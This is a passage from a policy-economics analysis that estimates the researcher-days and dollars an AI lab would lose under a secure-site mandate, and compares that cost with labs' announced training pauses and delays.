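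AI researchers can also leave their jobs with far less risk than weapons staff can. GAO notes that weapons staff often need direct experience in the nuclear weapons programme to become proficient, and some of what they learn is presumably of little use to other employers. Even so, many experienced staff have left for better-paid industries.

The laboratory's scientific record has the same limitation. Its staff do advanced research in secure rooms, which is good evidence that such research is possible. But nobody knows what the same scientists would have achieved if they could have used open networks and logged in during the evening, or how much researchers in San Francisco would achieve under rules they hadn't chosen.

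Los Alamos is therefore most useful as evidence about the later years of a mandate, after the people who won't accept it have left and been replaced. It suggests that such a workforce can be stable and can grow, but it is poor evidence about the first two years. An AI lab that opened a secure site with volunteers would have the same trouble interpreting its own results, because even if the first 50 people were perfectly happy there, that would be very weak evidence about the next 500.

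## Adding up the extra cost for 1,000 researchers

An estimate for an AI lab has to combine the evidence from Los Alamos and Kansas City with evidence on commutes, devices and vetting, and most of its inputs are partly guesses. The example is a San Francisco lab with 1,000 researchers, all covered by the rules. Each works 230 days a year and currently commutes half an hour each way.

### What office attendance already covers

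Losing home days would be a much smaller burden for researchers who already work mostly in person. A researcher who now works entirely from home would have to make 230 round trips a year, while one who already comes in four days a week would add only 46. If half of the travel time comes out of work, the first would lose about 14.4 days of work a year and the second 2.9. Existing attendance therefore reduces this burden by 11.5 days per researcher, or four-fifths. The Trip.com trial suggests that the true loss may be close to zero for both.

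Labs that already work in person would still have to deal with a distant site, phone restrictions and vetting. The economists who refused to move to Kansas City already had office jobs, and Anthropic's foreign employees lost access to its newest models in June regardless of how often they came to the office.

Long hours and in-person work make a mandate more expensive for these labs. Long hours increase the losses from a longer commute and from a ban on remote access. Because staff work in person, they live around one city. A company with employees all over the country might have some near any new site, but a San Francisco lab would have almost nobody near a site in the desert.

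### Low, middle and high values

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home days given up a year | 0 | 46 | 92 |
| Share of added travel that comes out of work | A quarter | Half | All |
| Extra travel each way, regional site | 30 minutes | 45 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Extra travel each way, remote site | None | None | 15 minutes |
| Days lost to device and after-hours limits | 17.5 | 35 | 70 |
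| Vetting | By the company, with interim access | By the company, without interim access | Government clearance, without interim access |
| Extra departures, city | 0% | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Extra departures, regional | 1% | 10.4% | 16.7% |
| Extra departures, remote | 10% | 40% | 75% |

The city departure rates come from the Trip.com trial, and the high rate is the top of its confidence interval. The low regional rate comes from the inventors whose offices moved. The middle and high regional rates add 8 and 12 percentage points for the longer drive, in line with the study of Nashville teachers. For the remote site, only the 75% figure comes from an actual move.

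The other inputs are assumptions. For devices and after-hours access, the middle value is the earlier rough estimate, and the low and high values are half and double that. People at the remote site live as close to work as they do now, except in the high case, where they drive 45 minutes, as many Los Alamos staff do. The 1,000 researchers include 300 foreign nationals and 100 permanent residents. Vetting comes before any move, with the same failure rates and waiting times as in the earlier example. Turnover afterwards is 5% a year, as at Los Alamos, although an AI lab's could well be higher.

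Replacing one person takes 115 researcher-days if the lab loses 10% of its staff, 230 if it loses 40% and 345 if it loses 75%, as in the Kansas City section. Each calculation here uses the figure for whichever of those rates is nearest to the share of staff lost, including both people who leave and people whom vetting excludes. Departure rates apply only to people who pass vetting, so nobody is counted twice.

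In the middle city case, for example, 46 extra round trips take each researcher 46 hours. Half of that is 23 hours, or 2.9 eight-hour days, which comes to about 2,900 researcher-days for 1,000 researchers. The cells below give the low, middle and high results in researcher-days.

| Loss | City | Regional | Remote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly: home days given up | 0 / 2,900 / 11,500 | 0 / 2,900 / 11,500 | 0 / 2,900 / 11,500 |
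| Yearly: added travel | 0 / 0 / 0 | 7,200 / 21,600 / 57,500 | 0 / 0 / 14,400 |
| Yearly: devices and after-hours access | 17,500 / 35,000 / 70,000 | 17,500 / 35,000 / 70,000 | 17,500 / 35,000 / 70,000 |
| Yearly: new hires waiting for vetting | 0 / 800 / 3,800 | 0 / 800 / 3,800 | 0 / 800 / 3,800 |
| Yearly total | 17,500 / 38,700 / 85,300 | 24,700 / 60,300 / 142,800 | 17,500 / 38,700 / 99,700 |
| One-off: exclusion | 3,500 / 3,500 / 96,100 | 3,500 / 3,500 / 96,100 | 3,500 / 6,900 / 144,200 |
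| One-off: waiting for vetting | 0 / 15,000 / 46,000 | 0 / 15,000 / 46,000 | 0 / 15,000 / 46,000 |
| One-off: departures | 0 / 2,600 / 6,200 | 1,200 / 11,600 / 22,300 | 11,200 / 89,200 / 150,800 |
| One-off total | 3,500 / 21,100 / 148,300 | 4,700 / 30,100 / 164,400 | 14,700 / 111,100 / 341,000 |

The group works 230,000 days a year, so it loses 17% of its time in the middle city case and 26% in the middle regional case. The inputs are very unlikely to all be at their high values at once. The totals also slightly overstate the loss in the first year or two, because vacant positions add no commuting time.

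Devices and after-hours access account for 90% of the yearly loss in the middle city case, and this input is also one of the least certain. Home days account for about 7%. If the researchers currently worked entirely from home, the yearly loss would be about 50,200 days instead of 38,700. On these figures, current attendance already accounts for a little under a quarter of the 50,200 days, and the mandate would add the rest.

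A distant site loses far more working time at first, but its staff don't face a long drive every day. In the middle case, its cumulative loss falls below the regional site's after almost four years. That is a weak argument for the distant site, because by then AI research may look completely different and some regional staff would have moved closer to work. The estimate also counts only working time, so it leaves out lasting damage to quality, such as Bean found after the move to Newport.

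### What changes the ranking

The next table gives losses over the first two years, including one-off losses. Each row changes one input and keeps the others at their middle values.

| Change | City | Regional | Remote |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98,500 | 150,700 | 188,500 |
| 300 covered staff | 29,600 | 45,200 | 42,100 |
| 50 covered staff | 4,900 | 7,500 | 7,000 |
| 10% refuse the distant site | 98,500 | 150,700 | 107,000 |
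| 75% refuse the distant site | 98,500 | 150,700 | 353,700 |
| Nationality bar, 300 foreign nationals | 150,300 | 206,400 | 277,500 |
| Nationality bar, 400 foreign nationals | 172,600 | 226,900 | 298,200 |
| After-hours access restored | 46,500 | 98,700 | 136,500 |
| After-hours losses doubled | 150,500 | 202,700 | 240,500 |

The city site loses the least research in every row, so these inputs affect only the order of the regional and remote sites. The departure rate affects that order most. If fewer than about 23% of staff refused to move, the remote site would lose less research over two years than the regional site, which is within driving distance. All three government moves lost about three times that share of staff or more, so a lab would need strong evidence from its own staff before assuming that so few would refuse.

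The number of covered staff changes how the two sites rank because a lab can replace a few people more quickly than hundreds. With 50 covered staff, about 20 would refuse the distant site, and the rest of the lab could help recruit and train their replacements. The difference between the sites is small, though, and would disappear if those 20 were as hard to do without as NIFA's budget staff.

The share of researchers who are foreign doesn't affect the number of days lost under company vetting. Under a nationality bar, a higher share means all three versions lose more days, but their order stays the same. Over two years, a city site with a nationality bar loses about as many days as a regional site without one, so the admission rule would matter as much to a government choosing between them as the 45-minute drive to the regional site.

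Restoring after-hours access would more than halve the loss at a city site. If all three sites got it, their cost ranking would stay the same. But if housing within a short walk of the remote site recovered about three-quarters of the after-hours loss there, and the other two sites had nothing similar, the remote site would become cheaper than the regional one. This estimate excludes the cost of building the housing.

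### From days to dollars

Anthropic's average cost per employee was $106,920 a month in the third quarter of 2026, according to company filings reported by Kabir (2026) in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*. That is about $1.28 million a year, or $5,580 per working day. The average covers the whole company, including sales staff and recruiters, so the figure for a technical employee is presumably higher.

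The daily cost is also mostly the accounting cost of shares. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 人力成本曝光*, reports that $1.1 billion of the quarter's $1.7 billion in staff costs was stock compensation for about 5,300 employees. Without the shares, a day of an employee's time costs a little under $2,000. The figure that includes shares is probably the better price for a researcher's time, because a rival would have to offer something similar.

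Computing power costs more than pay. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You's analysis for Epoch AI, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, or close to $40 billion a year. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of the first half's compute bill went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers. If at least half of the current spending also goes to research, that is about $20 billion a year. Dividing it among all 5,300 employees gives $16,400 per person per working day, roughly three times the average pay. The amount per researcher must be larger, since most other employees don't run experiments.

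| Middle case | City | Regional | Remote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly loss, priced at pay | $216 million | $336 million | $216 million |
| Research compute for the same days | $635 million | $989 million | $635 million |
| One-off loss, priced at pay | $118 million | $168 million | $620 million |
| Research compute for the same days | $346 million | $494 million | $1.8 billion |

The compute rows show the most a lab could waste at this price per day, since chips can keep running while a researcher is delayed. If only 15% of that compute went idle, roughly the share that OpenAI's researchers did not shift to other models under August's tighter controls, the waste would be about $2,500 per lost day, less than half of the pay.

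The waste could easily be larger. If 2,000 of Anthropic's 5,300 employees did research, which is only an assumption, each would direct about $43,500 of computing power a day, and 15% of that would exceed their average daily pay. Figures for chip use would also miss some of the waste, because an agent that misunderstands its task at nine in the evening may keep hundreds of chips fully occupied with useless work until morning.

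A vacancy saves the lab a salary, but the lab still has to pay for its chips. The pay rows therefore overstate the cash cost of empty jobs, although they remain a reasonable price for the missing work. The gap between spending on compute and spending on staff is also widening. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure and $3.152 billion on personnel in the first half of 2026, a ratio of less than three to one. By the third quarter the ratio was nearly six to one.

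### If AI does more of the research

Losing 17% of researchers' time could slow research by less than 17%, because progress also depends on compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and chips are useful only if researchers have ideas worth testing. If compute stays the same, progress slows by a little under 10% in the city case, where labour falls by 17%, and by about 15% at the regional site. If the lost days also waste 17% of compute, progress in the city case slows by the full 17%.

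In this model, labour can come from people or from AI, and AI's share seems to be growing quickly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough outside study so far, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica's summary of the study, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), reports that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI assistance tentatively explains about 80% of the acceleration. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks.

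Tadepalli disputes the 80%. He argues that if AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic would have had good reason to give them more computing power, and that allowing for this brings AI's share below half. For a secure site, how much AI speeds up research matters less than whether the agents can work without people.

If agents contribute half of a lab's research labour and keep working unattended, a 17% loss of human time removes only about 8% of all labour and slows progress in the city case by about 5%. But if the agents stop whenever nobody is there to direct them, the slowdown goes back to almost 10%. More than half of the longer successful tasks in OpenAI's data needed some human help, so the slowdown would probably fall between these two figures, at least for now.

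Agents might also let a lab put fewer people inside the secure site. If 500 researchers could do the work of 1,000, the lab would lose half as many researcher-days to the mandate, but each lost day would delay twice as much work, so the yearly loss of research would be the same. Higher output per person would reduce that loss only if the agents also needed less supervision.

A lab that needed only 500 of its 1,000 researchers inside could reduce the one-off losses by starting with those who were willing to go. Even if 40% refused a distant site, 600 would accept, so the lab could fill every place without dismissing anyone or waiting a year for replacements. The volunteers might not include its best people. Still, staffing the site this way could remove much of the remote version's 89,200-day departure loss, which is more than better shuttles or housing would probably save.

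### Delays the labs have accepted

The middle city slowdown happens to be close to Aschenbrenner's illustrative 10%. The estimate leaves out the extreme separation between teams that Thiergart warned against. A lab that adopted it would lose more than the tables show.

At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had put off pretraining its next model, partly for security. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says the delay will last at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. No incident prompted the delay. He calls six weeks very substantial because leading American labs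 are rarely more than a few months apart.

At a slowdown of almost 10%, the city mandate would lose five weeks of progress a year. That is a larger sacrifice than Anthropic's delay of one training run, though the two look similar, because Anthropic's other research continued during the delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports modelling by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which found that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. He thinks this is a slight underestimate. By that measure, a year in a secure city office would set progress back more than ten times as much.

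A closer comparison is another Anthropic measure, an experiment in which the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland expects that continuing this as AI took over more of the research would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. For a wait of 60 to 90 days, the expected delays are about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. If full automation of AI research is about a year away, the secure-site estimate of five weeks a year falls between the delays the two policies would cause to that milestone. The comparison is rough because delays in Lifland's model compound as better AI speeds up research, while the secure-site estimate leaves out compounding.

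Labs have also stopped work at short notice. Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents in July, and that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks. These pauses show that frontier labs will give up weeks of training when they think the danger is serious enough. But a company can end a pause whenever it likes, and a pause doesn't require staff to sell their homes, surrender their phones or wait for clearances.
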